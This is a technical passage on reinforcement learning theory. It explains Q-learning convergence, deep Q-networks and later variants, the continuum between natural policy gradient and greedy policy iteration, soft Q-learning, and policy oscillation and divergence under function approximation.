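Christopher Watkins introduced this rule in his PhD thesis of 1989. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved in detail that the estimates converge to Q∗ with probability 1, under these conditions:

- the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, and there are finitely many of each
- the rewards are bounded, and either γ is below 1 or every episode is certain to end eventually
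- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often
- for each state and action, the step sizes have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite one.

Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet the last condition. Their sum is large enough to overcome any initial error, and they shrink fast enough for the noise to average out. Watkins and Dayan conceded that trying everything infinitely often may seem a strong requirement, but argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with a weaker one when outcomes are random.

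Their proof turns the agent's experience into a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size for one step, and the latest card is on top of the pile. A player who wants to take action a in state s goes down the pile to the first card with that state and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward, moves to the next state on the card and continues with the cards below it. On tails, the player keeps looking down the pile for another card with the same state and action. If the player reaches the bottom, they receive the initial estimate for s and a, and the game ends.

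The optimal action values of this game equal Q-learning's current estimates. As the pile grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real environment, so the estimates approach Q∗.

### Learning from any policy's data

The two-state problem has no randomness to average out, so the agent can use a step size of 1 and simply replace each estimate with its target. Suppose it has a record of three episodes that other agents produced. The first agent started in A, chose "go" and then "stop", and received nothing. The second started in B and chose "go" for a reward of 4. The third chose "stop" in A for a reward of 1. With all estimates at 0 to begin with, Q-learning proceeds as follows:

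| Step from the record | Target | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "go" in A, reward 0, on to B | 0 + max(0, 0) | Q(A, go) = 0 |
| "stop" in B, reward 0, end | 0 | Q(B, stop) = 0 |
| "go" in B, reward 4, end | 4 | Q(B, go) = 4 |
| "stop" in A, reward 1, end | 1 | Q(A, stop) = 1 |
| "go" in A again, reward 0, on to B | 0 + max(4, 0) | Q(A, go) = 4 |

After five updates every estimate is correct and the greedy policy is optimal, although no recorded episode that started in A earned more than 1. The agent has combined the first step of one episode with the only step of another. It can do this because the value of B, learned from one episode, is used to update the value of any action that leads to B. Averaging the recorded returns would not have worked, since the only return after "go" in A was 0. Watkins and Dayan's theorem covers such records because it does not require each step to begin where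 the previous one ended.

It also does not matter how the other agents chose their actions. Once an agent has taken "go" in A, the reward and next state depend only on the environment. The target then uses the highest estimated action value in B, whichever action the agent took there. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, unlike REINFORCE.

Singh and colleagues say the benefit is that exploration can, at least in concept, be separated from control. An agent can act at random and still learn the values of the best policy. But the record has to cover the actions that matter. If none of the three agents had tried "go" in B, its estimate would have stayed at 0 and the learner would have chosen "stop" in A.

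### Deep Q-networks

The theorem covers only tables, but Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind made Q-learning work with a neural network in 2015. Their deep Q-network (DQN) took in the screen of an Atari video game and produced an estimated value for each action. It learned by reducing the squared error

[r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]²,

where θ stands for the network's parameters and θ⁻ for an older copy of them.

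Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that DQN outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 of 49 games, using the same network design and settings for every game. On more than half of the games, it exceeded 75% of a professional player's level, on a scale where random play counts as 0%. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it, a strategy whose reward comes only later.

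Two devices kept the training stable. The first, the replay buffer, stores past steps, and the network trains on random samples from it. Random sampling helps because successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and gradient descent works best on independent samples. Kumaran and Hassabis report that switching replay off severely reduced performance. Replay also lets the agent use each step many times, which is valid because Q-learning can learn from an older policy's data. Watkins and Dayan had foreseen this use of old experience, and pointed out that replaying the same steps forever amounts to finding the best policy for the recorded sample of the environment, which may differ from the environment itself.

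The second device is the target network, the older copy θ⁻, which DQN keeps fixed for a while and then refreshes. Without this copy, every update to the network would also change the target. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, lists such moving targets among the causes of unstable learning.

The survey also describes Double DQN, which reduces the bias caused by taking the maximum of estimated values. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently and equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is then 1 three times out of four, so the maximum averages 0.5 instead of 0. Double DQN chooses the action with one network and takes its value from the other. Researchers later combined it with several other changes in an agent called Rainbow, which became the standard reference for value-based methods.

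### Q-learning without replay or target networks

The replay buffer takes up a lot of memory, and the target network delays learning because its values are out of date. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) removed both in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*. Their parallelised Q-network (PQN) plays many copies of a game at once and trains on the steps as they come in. The copies are in different situations at any moment, which provides much of the variety that a replay buffer would.

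PQN relies on LayerNorm for stability. LayerNorm rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size, whatever the source of the data. Without it, errors can grow without limit when the data come from a different policy than the one whose values the agent is learning. Gallici and colleagues proved that temporal-difference updates converge with LayerNorm and a small penalty on large weights, if the network is wide enough. The updates converge to a point where they average to zero, which need not be close to the true values.

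PQN also looks further ahead than DQN. Its target for each step is

Rₜ = rₜ + γ[λRₜ₊₁ + (1 − λ) max Q(sₜ₊₁, a′)],

a mixture of the next step's target and the usual maximum. At λ = 0 this is Q-learning's target, and at λ = 1 it is the return that actually followed, at least when the episode ends within the recorded stretch. On a sample of ten Atari games, λ = 0.65 did much better than λ = 0.

On those ten games, PQN reached a higher final score than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method of direct policy optimisation, and trained in 1 hour instead of 2.5. On all 57 games, it matched Rainbow's median score after an extra 100 million frames. Rainbow needs about three days of training per game, and Gallici and colleagues report that PQN is 50 times faster. On Craftax, a long survival game with many tasks, PQN and PPO scored similarly, at 16% and 15.3% of the maximum. Adding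 a million-step replay buffer made PQN's training about six times slower and didn't change its final performance.

PQN reached human level on 40 of the 57 Atari games and did worst on those where rewards are hard to find. Gallici and colleagues blamed its ε-greedy exploration for this, since it is too simple for such games. Later work has built on their training method. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), for example, changes the part of the network that processes the image.

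### Larger networks and longer tasks

Networks for language and vision usually improve as they grow, but value networks have often got worse. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) suspected that training with squared error was the cause. Their network divides the range of possible values into bins and outputs a probability for each bin, rather than a single number for Q(s, a). The estimate of Q(s, a) is the average of the bin values, weighted by these probabilities. The target is still r + γ max Q(s′, a′), but they spread it over about six neighbouring bins in a bell curve and train the network to match the resulting probabilities, as one would train a classifier.

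This change raised performance by about 30% on Atari games with networks made of several expert modules, and by 67% on a simulated robot that picks up kitchen objects. When a single network played 40 Atari games, making it larger stopped improving performance with the squared error but kept improving it with the classification loss. Farebrother and colleagues also trained a network on the action values that the chess engine Stockfish assigned to moves in 10 million games. Acting greedily without search, it solved chess puzzles nearly as well as AlphaZero did with 400 search simulations. This is evidence for acting greedily on good values, but the network did not have to learn those values from reward.

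Part of the benefit seems to come from handling noise. In the usual Atari test, the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. When Farebrother and colleagues turned this off, the two losses performed about equally well. A network that had the bins but trained on the squared error showed no gain, so the bins alone were not enough.

Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *TQL*, found a different obstacle in transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer's attention weights set how much each part of its input counts. As their value networks grew, these weights concentrated on a few parts of the input, and in one case the average success rate fell from 46% to 6%. They added a term to the training loss that keeps the weights spread out. Performance then rose with size, by up to 43% from the smallest network to the largest, on 25 simulated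 robot and puzzle tasks.

Dong and colleagues trained their agent on a fixed set of recorded data. In this setting, a purely greedy agent may choose an action that is missing from the data and whose value the network overestimates, and it can't correct the error by trying the action. They therefore trained a separate policy to seek high values while staying close to the recorded actions. This makes their agent less purely value-based than DQN, although its improvement still comes from the learned values. A separate policy also removes the need to search for the highest-valued action, which is easy with a few buttons but hard with the continuous movements of a robot arm.

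Long tasks cause a further problem, because each estimate depends on the next. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) showed in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* that on a fixed path with no randomness, the error in a state's value is exactly the sum of the one-step errors from there to the end. If these one-step errors are random and largely independent, their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps. Errors of 0.1 per step then add up to about 1 over 100 steps and 10 over 10,000, so the value at the start can be far off even when the training loss is low.

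Targets that follow the recorded episode for several steps shorten this chain, but they include any mistakes in the record. In the two-state problem, if the record shows "go" in A and then "stop" in B, a two-step target for "go" in A is 0, while the correct value is 4. At each step, Xu and colleagues draw several candidate actions from a model of the policy that produced the data. They extend the target through the recorded action only if its estimated value is at least as high as the best candidate's, and otherwise use the one-step target. Once the estimates for B are right, "stop" fails this test and the target is 4.

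The test problem was a combination lock, a row of states in which one action moves the agent forward and the other returns it to the start. The method had the lowest value error across rows of different lengths, whereas one-step targets accumulated errors and fixed-length targets failed when the record contained mistakes. It also outperformed earlier methods on long simulated tasks, especially the hardest. Most of its targets still covered only one or a few steps, so its advantage came mainly from choosing the right targets to extend.

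## The case that the two are one method with different steps

A gradient step changes the action probabilities slightly, while a greedy step replaces them outright, but both use the action values of the current policy. Sutton later moved closer to the opposing view. *Natural Actor–Critic Algorithms* (Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues, 2009) describes actor-critic methods as online approximations to policy iteration.

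The policy gradient theorem already contains the connection, as Bhandari and Russo (2020), in *On the Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for Finite MDPs*, point out. Consider the sum

M(π′) = Σ d(s) Σ π′(a|s) Q(s, a),

in which the visits d and the values Q belong to the current policy π, and only π′ varies. According to the theorem, M and J have the same slope at π′ = π. A gradient method takes a short step up this slope. Policy iteration goes straight to the π′ that maximises M, which is the greedy policy if the agent visits every state.

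In the two-state problem at p = 0.5, suppose the agent can choose "go" with a separate probability in each state, p₁ in A and p₂ in B. Then M = 1 × (2p₁ + 1 − p₁) + 0.5 × 4p₂ = 1 + p₁ + 2p₂. The slopes in p₁ and p₂ are 1 and 2, which add up to the 3 found earlier, and M is largest when the agent always chooses "go" (p₁ = p₂ = 1).

### The natural gradient

The ordinary gradient is a poor way to connect the two methods, because its direction and length depend on how the policy is parameterised. At p = 0.5, a gradient step with step size α raises p by 3α if the parameter is p itself, but by only about 0.19α if the parameter is the gap between the softmax scores of "go" and "stop".

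Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, removed most of this dependence with an idea from the statistician Shun-ichi Amari, which is to measure the length of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities. The measure is the Fisher information matrix,

F = Σ d(s) Σ π(a|s) ∇ln π(a|s) ∇ln π(a|s)ᵀ,

and the natural gradient is F⁻¹∇J. Among all small steps that change the probabilities by the same amount, averaged over the states the agent visits, the step along the natural gradient raises J the most.

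With p as the parameter, ∇ln π is ±2 at p = 0.5, so F = 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. The ordinary gradient is 3, and the natural gradient is 3/6 = 0.5. With the score gap as the parameter, F is 0.375, the ordinary gradient is 0.75 and the natural gradient is 0.75/0.375 = 2. A natural gradient step of size α then raises the gap by 2α, which raises p by about 0.5α, the same change as in the first calculation.

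The value 0.5 has appeared before, as the weight of the compatible critic in the same problem. Kakade proved that this always happens. A compatible critic estimates the value of an action as wᵀ∇ln π(a|s). When its squared error is at a minimum,

Σ d(s) Σ π(a|s) ∇ln π(a|s) [∇ln π(a|s)ᵀw − Q(s, a)] = 0.

The terms with w add up to Fw and the terms with Q add up to ∇J, so Fw = ∇J and w = F⁻¹∇J. This w is the natural gradient, so an agent that has fitted such a critic can make the update θ ← θ + αw without computing F. Methods that do this are called natural actor-critic methods. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) also names the natural gradient as the basis of PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimisation.

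### An unlimited step is a greedy step

Kakade's second result concerns softmax policies whose scores are weighted sums of features, θᵀx(s, a). A step of size α along the natural gradient changes the scores to θᵀx(s, a) + αwᵀx(s, a), where w is the critic's weight vector. As α grows, the second term outweighs the first, and the policy's probability concentrates on the action with the highest wᵀx(s, a). This action also has the highest value under the critic, because the critic's centred features differ from x(s, a) by the same amount for every action in a state, so in the limit the policy is greedy with respect to the critic.

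An unlimited step along the ordinary gradient leads to an action that is better than average, but not necessarily the best. Suppose three actions have values of 0, 1 and 2, and the agent chooses them with probabilities 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05. Their advantages are −0.6, 0.4 and 1.4. With a separate score for each action, the ordinary gradient multiplies each advantage by the action's probability, which gives −0.27, 0.2 and 0.07. The second action's score rises fastest, so an unlimited step makes the agent always take it. The natural gradient uses the advantages without multiplying them by the probabilities, so it raises the third action's score fastest.

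When every state has its own scores, the natural gradient update takes a simple form, which *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) writes as

new π(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(α Adv(s, a)).

Take a state with two equally likely actions whose advantages are +1 and −1. The update multiplies the odds of the better action by exp(2α):

| Step size α | Odds of the better action | Probability of the better action |
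|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 7.39 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 22,026 | 0.99995 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 1 |

No boundary separates the gradient steps at the top of this table from the greedy step at the bottom.

The state visitation d cancels out of the update because it multiplies both the gradient and the Fisher matrix. Kakade showed how much this can matter with a two-state example. Staying put earns 1 per step in the first state and 2 in the second, while moving between them earns nothing. The agent initially spends 80% of its time in the first state. The ordinary gradient makes it learn faster there, so it learns to stay in the first state, which cuts its visits to the second and slows learning there even more. Its share of time in the second state fell as low as one ten-millionth before it found the best policy. The natural gradient found that policy in about a ten-millionth of the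 time. However, Kakade calculated these gradients exactly, whereas an agent that learns from experience has to visit the second state to estimate its values, whichever gradient it follows.

In the two-state problem of the earlier sections, the gradient led from p = 0.1 to the policy that always stops, while policy iteration found the best one. The gradient failed because its agent used one parameter for both states, whereas the greedy agent could choose separately in A and B. Small steps were not the cause. If the gradient agent has a separate score for each state and takes very small natural gradient steps, the probability of "go" in A falls only from 0.1 to about 0.09. By then "go" is likely enough in B to be worth choosing in A too, and both probabilities rise towards 1. With larger steps (α = 5), the probability in A drops to about 0.006 and then jumps almost to 1, much as it does under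 policy iteration.

### How far the continuum extends

Larger steps generally help when the values are exact and every state has its own scores. Bhandari and Russo proved that if the natural gradient method uses the best step size at each update, its remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor per update, as in policy iteration. The same proof covers three related methods. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) lets the step size go to infinity in a general family of such methods and obtains policy iteration with its usual rate of convergence. In *Linear Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Log Linear Policies*, Du, Gower and colleagues used geometrically growing step sizes to extend the fast rate to policies whose scores are weighted sums of features.

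A full step to the greedy policy isn't always best, even with exact values. In a randomly generated problem with two states and three actions, Bhandari and Russo found that one of the related methods did best by going 83% of the way. They warn that their results do not cover the ordinary gradient in θ, and that small steps may be critical when the values are approximate.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning*, extended the continuum from policy iteration to Q-learning. Their agent does not evaluate each policy fully. It changes the policy by a step based on its current estimates of Q, then moves each estimate once towards

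r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′), summed over the next actions a′.

When the policy step is unlimited, π is greedy, the sum becomes max Q(s′, a′), and the method is Q-learning. Li and colleagues call the version with finite steps a "smoothed" Q-learning algorithm. Like Q-learning, it can learn from data collected by another policy that keeps exploring.

### A whole sequence of greedy updates

Kakade's result covers a single update. Repeating it with the same large step does not reproduce policy iteration, because each update adds to the scores from earlier ones, whereas a greedy policy depends only on the latest action values. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) shows that after k updates, the policy is proportional to the starting policy multiplied by the exponential of the sum of all past action values, each weighted by its step size.

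Suppose the first update has a step of 1,000 and advantages of +1 and −1, so the gap between the two scores becomes 2,000. If the advantages then swap, a second step of 1,000 brings the gap back to 0. The actions are now equally likely, whereas a greedy agent would have switched to the other action. If the second step is 10,000 instead, the gap becomes −18,000 and the agent switches too.

Wagner (2011), in *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration*, turned this into a theorem. Let a natural actor-critic method and a greedy method use the same features and the same kind of fitted critic. The policies of the first approach those of the second at every update if

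- the first step size goes to infinity, α₀ → ∞
- each step size becomes infinitely larger than the one before, αₖ/αₖ₋₁ → ∞
- the starting parameters are finite, and the natural gradients stay away from both zero and infinity.

These step sizes are useless in practice because a normal-sized step taken after one of them has no visible effect. Wagner therefore gave a second version, which scales θ down whenever its length exceeds a limit c. This version approaches greedy updates as c → ∞ and α/c → ∞, and a constant step size is enough. With a finite c, the policy keeps some randomness, roughly like a softmax policy with a temperature of 1/c. The temperature τ divides the scores before the exponential, so a low temperature makes the policy nearly greedy. Lowering α moves the method back towards the usual natural actor-critic. Wagner ran this version on Tetris with a very large step size and found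 that it could reproduce the behaviour of greedy updates. He also argued that when greedy methods cycle between policies, they are overshooting a target that smaller steps would reach.

### What a soft-greedy method gives up

An obvious compromise is to keep learning action values but act on them through a softmax with a moderate temperature. Wagner, in *Optimistic policy iteration and natural actor-critic* (2013), compared this approach with the natural gradient. After each evaluation, the learner moves its value weights w a fraction κ of the way towards the newly fitted weights ŵ, and the policy parameters are θ = w/τ. With a constant temperature, dividing the update by τ gives

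θ ← θ + (κ/τ)ŵ − κθ.

Since ŵ is the natural gradient, this is a natural actor-critic update with step size κ/τ and an extra term, −κθ, that shrinks the old parameters. When κ = 1, the old parameters drop out and the policy depends only on the latest evaluation. If κ and τ go to zero together, the extra term vanishes, leaving the natural actor-critic method. This theorem therefore makes natural actor-critic a limiting case of soft-greedy updates, while the earlier one made greedy updates a limiting case of natural actor-critic updates.

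The shrinking term causes a problem when the best policy is random, as it can be if the agent sees only part of the state. The method stops changing only if ŵ = w. At the best policy the gradient is zero, so ŵ = 0. Then w and θ must also be zero, and a softmax with zero parameters chooses all actions with equal probability. A soft-greedy method therefore cannot settle on an optimal policy unless that policy is uniformly random, which is the pathological case Wagner excludes. He also proved that the method cannot converge to a policy arbitrarily close to an optimal one if the returns are bounded and the temperature does not go to zero. The results hold for any κ, but they assume a softmax policy, a critic that is linear in its weights, and unbiased value estimates.

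Wagner's example is a problem with two states that look identical to the agent. Choosing "right" in the first state ends the episode with nothing, and "left" leads to the second. There, "right" earns 1 and "left" earns 1/4. If the agent chooses "left" with probability q, its expected return is q − ¾q², which is highest at q = 2/3. Working through the updates from q = 0.5, with exact averages and κ = 1, gives:

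| Method | Probability of "left" |
|---|---|
| Soft-greedy, τ = 1 | settles at 0.53 |
| Soft-greedy, τ = 0.3 | settles at 0.57 |
| Soft-greedy, τ = 0.1 | swings between 0.08 and almost 1 |
| Natural gradient, α = 1 | settles at 0.67 |

A high temperature prevents the oscillation but leaves the policy short of the optimum. Lowering the temperature brings the policy closer until the oscillation begins. The loss in return is small here, 0.32 at τ = 1 against a maximum of 0.33. Wagner accepted that both the loss and the oscillation could be negligible in a given task.

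### Entropy bonuses and soft Q-learning

The soft-greedy method acts randomly although its objective gives it no reason to. One can put the reason into the objective by paying the agent for randomness. The entropy of a policy in a state is

H = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s),

which is 0 for a deterministic choice and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for two equally likely actions. With entropy regularisation, the agent receives τH on top of the reward at every step. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (2016) describes this as common practice in policy gradient methods, where it encourages exploration.

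The bonus makes the best policy a softmax of the action values. Define a soft state value, V = τ ln Σ exp(Q/τ), where the sum runs over the actions. For any policy in that state,

Σ π(a) Q(a) + τH = V − τ KL(π, π∗), where π∗(a) = exp((Q(a) − V)/τ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative and is zero only if the two are equal, so the left-hand side is largest when π = π∗. With action values of +1 and −1, the better action has probability 0.55, 0.88 and 0.99995 at temperatures of 10, 1 and 0.2. Natural gradient steps of 0.1, 1 and 5 from equal odds give the same probabilities because, as Bhandari and Russo note, with an entropy bonus a natural gradient step of 1/τ takes any policy to the softmax of its action values at temperature τ.

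Soft Q-learning replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with the soft value V, so the target becomes r + γV(s′). As τ goes to zero, V approaches the highest action value and the method becomes ordinary Q-learning.

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, showed that this method follows a policy gradient. Their argument is simplest for a single decision with reward r. Rearranging the formula for π∗ gives

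Q(a) = V + τ ln π(a),

so the estimates of Q contain both a policy and a state value. The gradient of the squared error ½(Q(a) − r)² is therefore

(Q(a) − r)(τ∇ln π(a) + ∇V).

Averaging the gradient over actions drawn from π removes V from the part with ∇ln π, where it acts as a baseline. That part is then −τ times the policy gradient of the expected reward plus bonus. The part with ∇V is the gradient of ½(V − target)², where the target is the expected reward plus bonus, held fixed. Lowering the value loss therefore raises the regularised return and fits the state value at the same time, as an actor-critic method does.

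Suppose that two actions earn 3 and 1, that both estimates start at 0, and that τ = 1. With a step size of 1, the average changes in the estimates are:

| Part of the update | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Value fitting | +1 | +1 |
| Soft Q-learning update | +1.5 | +0.5 |

The value-fitting part changes both estimates equally, so it doesn't affect the policy here. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains that a policy gradient cannot determine a constant added to all the action values in a state, and that the value-fitting part supplies this constant.

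Schulman and colleagues extended the calculation to sequences of decisions by holding the targets and the distribution of visited states fixed while differentiating. They also showed that a damped form of soft Q-learning, which fits each estimate to a point only part of the way to its target, takes a natural gradient step if the state values stay fixed during the update.

### What the equivalence leaves out

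The equality holds for average gradients, but single samples can differ. It also fixes the relative weight of the two parts, with value fitting counting 1/τ times as much as the policy gradient. At the usual τ = 0.01 that ratio is 100, whereas A2C, the actor-critic method used for comparison, normally has a ratio of 0.5. A ratio of 100 made learning unstable in both methods, so Schulman and colleagues rescaled the two parts of the Q-learning update to match A2C. The learning curves were then almost identical in most of the Atari games they tried. This supports the equivalence of the two parts, but the rescaled update is no longer the gradient of the squared error that defines Q-learning.

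The difference in what the methods minimise matters most when the value estimates share parameters. Suppose two actions earn −1 and −2, and a network with a single parameter θ estimates their values as 2θ and θ. Any positive θ ranks them correctly. At θ = 0, where both actions are equally likely, the policy gradient part of the update pushes θ up by 0.25, but the value-fitting part pushes it down by 2.25. The squared error, weighted equally over the two actions, is lowest at θ = −0.8. The estimates are then −1.6 and −0.8, so the greedy agent takes the worse action, whereas a learner that follows only the policy gradient raises θ and favours the better one.

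The two methods also differ in where their data can come from. The baseline drops out only if the actions come from the current softmax policy, so an agent that uses a replay buffer does not follow this policy gradient, though its one-step targets remain valid. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) proves, for an idealised model of a neural network trained with added noise, that soft Q-learning converges when its data come from a fixed distribution, which another policy may have produced.

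A method can also drop the policy gradient and keep only the relation between the policy and the values. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for the best regularised policy, this relation holds along any sequence of actions, however they were chosen. Its algorithm, Path Consistency Learning, trains a policy and a state value together by reducing violations of the relation, and can use both new and old data.

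## Does acting greedily on approximate values settle on a policy?

Sutton and colleagues object that a small change in estimated values can switch a greedy policy's action. If two actions have estimated values of 1.00 and 1.01, raising the first estimate by 0.02 switches the greedy agent's action, while a softmax policy with a temperature of 1 would change each action's probability by only half a percentage point. How serious this is depends on how much return the agent loses by taking the wrong action and on whether the switching ever stops.

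Acting greedily loses a limited amount of return if the estimates are good. If every estimated action value is within e of Q∗, the agent can mistake a worse action for the best one only when their true values differ by at most 2e. With discounting, the losses over all steps then add up to at most 2e/(1 − γ). Rawat gives a slightly tighter bound from 1994, 2γe/(1 − γ), for agents that estimate state values and look one step ahead. The policy may jump, but the lost return shrinks to zero as the estimates improve.

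This argument holds only if the estimates are close to the optimal values. In policy iteration, the agent estimates the values of its current policy, and those values change whenever the policy does.

### The greedy partition

*Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2010) explains how acting greedily on approximate values can fail to settle on a policy. Suppose the value estimates depend on a vector of weights w. The space of weights divides into regions, one for each deterministic policy, containing the weights that make that policy greedy. Bertsekas calls this the greedy partition. Evaluating a policy produces the weights that fit it best. If those weights lie in the policy's own region, the greedy step returns the same policy and the method stops. Otherwise, the method moves to the policy whose region contains them.

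When the values are exact, only an optimal policy has weights in its own region, but when they are approximate, there may be no policy that does. The method must then end up repeating a cycle of policies, because there are only finitely many.

Bertsekas gives an example with two states, restated here with rewards in place of his costs. In state 1 the agent can stay or leave, and in state 2 it can only return to state 1. Staying earns 1 and moving earns nothing. Staying fails with a tiny probability, so the agent occasionally reaches state 2. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always stays has a value of about 10 in state 1 and 9 in state 2, while one that always leaves gets 0. The agent has a single weight w and estimates the two values as w and 2w.

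| Policy evaluated | Fitted w | Staying seems worth | Leaving seems worth | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always leave | 0 | 1 | 0 | always stay |
| always stay | 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | always leave |

The weight fitted to each policy makes the other policy greedy, so the agent alternates forever between the best policy and the worst. The error is in the value of state 2. An agent that stays is almost always in state 1, so the fit is accurate for state 1, but it gives state 2 a value of 20 when the true value is 9.

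A method that settles can still settle on a bad policy. If staying earns −1 instead of 1, the fitted weights are −10 for staying and 0 for leaving, and each policy is greedy for its own weight. The agent keeps whichever policy it starts with, even the worse one. Bertsekas compares this to a gradient method that ends at a poor local optimum.

Smaller steps would stop the cycle in the original example, but they would not correct the estimates. Staying looks better when w is below 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, and leaving looks better when w is above that. An actor-critic agent that uses the same features and temporal-difference learning therefore settles at w ≈ 1.11. At that value, it stays with probability 0.64 and its return from state 1 is about 4.8, less than half the best possible. The exact policy gradient would lead it to stay every time.

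The greedy agent's jumps across w = 1.11 are the overshooting that Wagner described. In cases like this one, he traced it to an opportunity that exists only in the estimates and disappears from them when the agent tries to exploit it.

### What settling is worth

Bertsekas compares two bounds on the loss from approximate policy iteration. Let e now be the largest error in the estimated state values of any policy the agent evaluates. In general, the loss in the long run is at most

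2γe/(1 − γ)².

If the policy settles, the loss is at most

2γe/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99 and e = 1, the bounds are 19,800 and 198.

The smaller bound has a short proof. Let V be the true value of the settled policy and U the agent's estimate of it. The best one-step lookahead from V takes the best action in each state. Replacing V with U changes the result by at most γe. The policy is greedy for U, so its own action is now the best one. Changing U back to V while keeping that action changes the result by at most another γe and gives the policy's own one-step lookahead, which equals V by the Bellman equation. The best lookahead therefore gains at most 2γe over V. Repeating it is value iteration, whose further gains are at most 2γ²e, 2γ³e and so on, so the total gain is at most 2γe/(1 − γ).

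If the policy does not settle, each round multiplies the existing loss by at most γ but can add a new loss of up to 2γe/(1 − γ). These additions accumulate to the larger bound.

Both bounds are weak when γ is close to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100, so a bound of 198 on the loss excludes no policy. Guaranteeing a loss below 10 requires errors below about 0.05 if the policy settles and 0.0005 if it does not. The bounds are also pessimistic. In the two-state example, the largest error is 11, which gives a general bound of 1,980, but the actual loss never exceeds 10. Bertsekas says the general bound is tight in theory but tends to be conservative in practice.

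He also proved that policy iteration always settles with some kinds of approximation. The simplest kind sorts the states into groups and gives every state in a group the same value. Raising the target for any state then never lowers a fitted value, and the usual proof for exact policy iteration still works. In the two-state example, if both states share a value, staying looks better by 1 whatever that value is, so the agent stays. But grouping severely restricts the features an agent can use.

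### Chattering

DQN and similar agents change their policy after every small update of the weights, without waiting for a full evaluation. In the two-state example, an agent with w below 1.11 stays, and updates from its experience raise w towards 10. Once w passes 1.11, the agent leaves, and the updates lower w towards 0. The weight settles near 1.11 while the policy keeps switching. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this chattering, and reports that policy oscillations occur generically with temporal-difference methods, often in very simple problems.

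Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, showed that an agent acting greedily on approximate values can fail to settle on a policy even if it can represent Q∗ exactly. They ran a variant of DQN with a replay buffer and a target network on a problem with two states and two actions. The variant used a weighted sum of two features instead of a neural network, and one setting of the weights gave Q∗. Three runs started from the same weights, for which the greedy policy was already optimal. One run ended at a suboptimal policy, another kept switching between two suboptimal policies, and the third ended at the optimal policy.

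Their explanation uses the greedy partition, which divides the weights into regions where the policy is fixed. Within a region, the average update pulls the weights towards a single point. If that point lies inside the region, the weights can get stuck there even if the policy is poor. If the updates on both sides of a boundary point towards it, the weights slide along the boundary and the policy chatters. In 1999, Sutton had listed the behaviour of such methods among the open theoretical questions of reinforcement learning.

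### Values that diverge

In these examples the weights stay finite and only the policy fails to settle. Divergence, in which the value estimates grow without limit, is a separate problem that can occur even if the policy being evaluated never changes.

The features of the two-state example are enough to show how the weight w can diverge. Suppose the agent is learning the value of always leaving, for which all rewards and the correct weight are 0. A move from state 1 to state 2 shifts the estimate w toward 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which increases a positive w. The move back shifts the estimate 2w toward 0.9w, which decreases w by more. An agent that makes both moves equally often brings w to 0. But if it learns from another policy's record that contains only moves from state 1 to state 2, w grows by the same percentage at every update. Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample, the best-known case, also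 has rewards of 0 and updates states at different frequencies from those at which the policy visits them.

An actor-critic method can also diverge if its critic bootstraps while learning from another policy's data. The risk therefore comes from combining bootstrapping, shared weights and off-policy data, whether or not the agent acts greedily.

Recent proofs rule out divergence, under certain kinds of exploration, for Q-learning with linear features, where researchers had long thought it possible. Building on a proof by Meyn from the previous year, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) showed in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* that the unmodified algorithm's weights approach a bounded set at a known rate if the agent explores with a suitable mixture of random and softmax choices. The softmax divides its scores by the length of the weight vector once that length exceeds 1, so growing weights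 alone do not make the agent greedier (*Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

*On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) gives a similar result for Sarsa, which learns from the value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the highest value among the available actions. If the algorithm keeps the weights within a fixed limit, they approach a bounded region no matter how sharply the policy changes with the estimates. A bounded region can contain weights for many policies, so neither result rules out oscillation.

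### Policy churn

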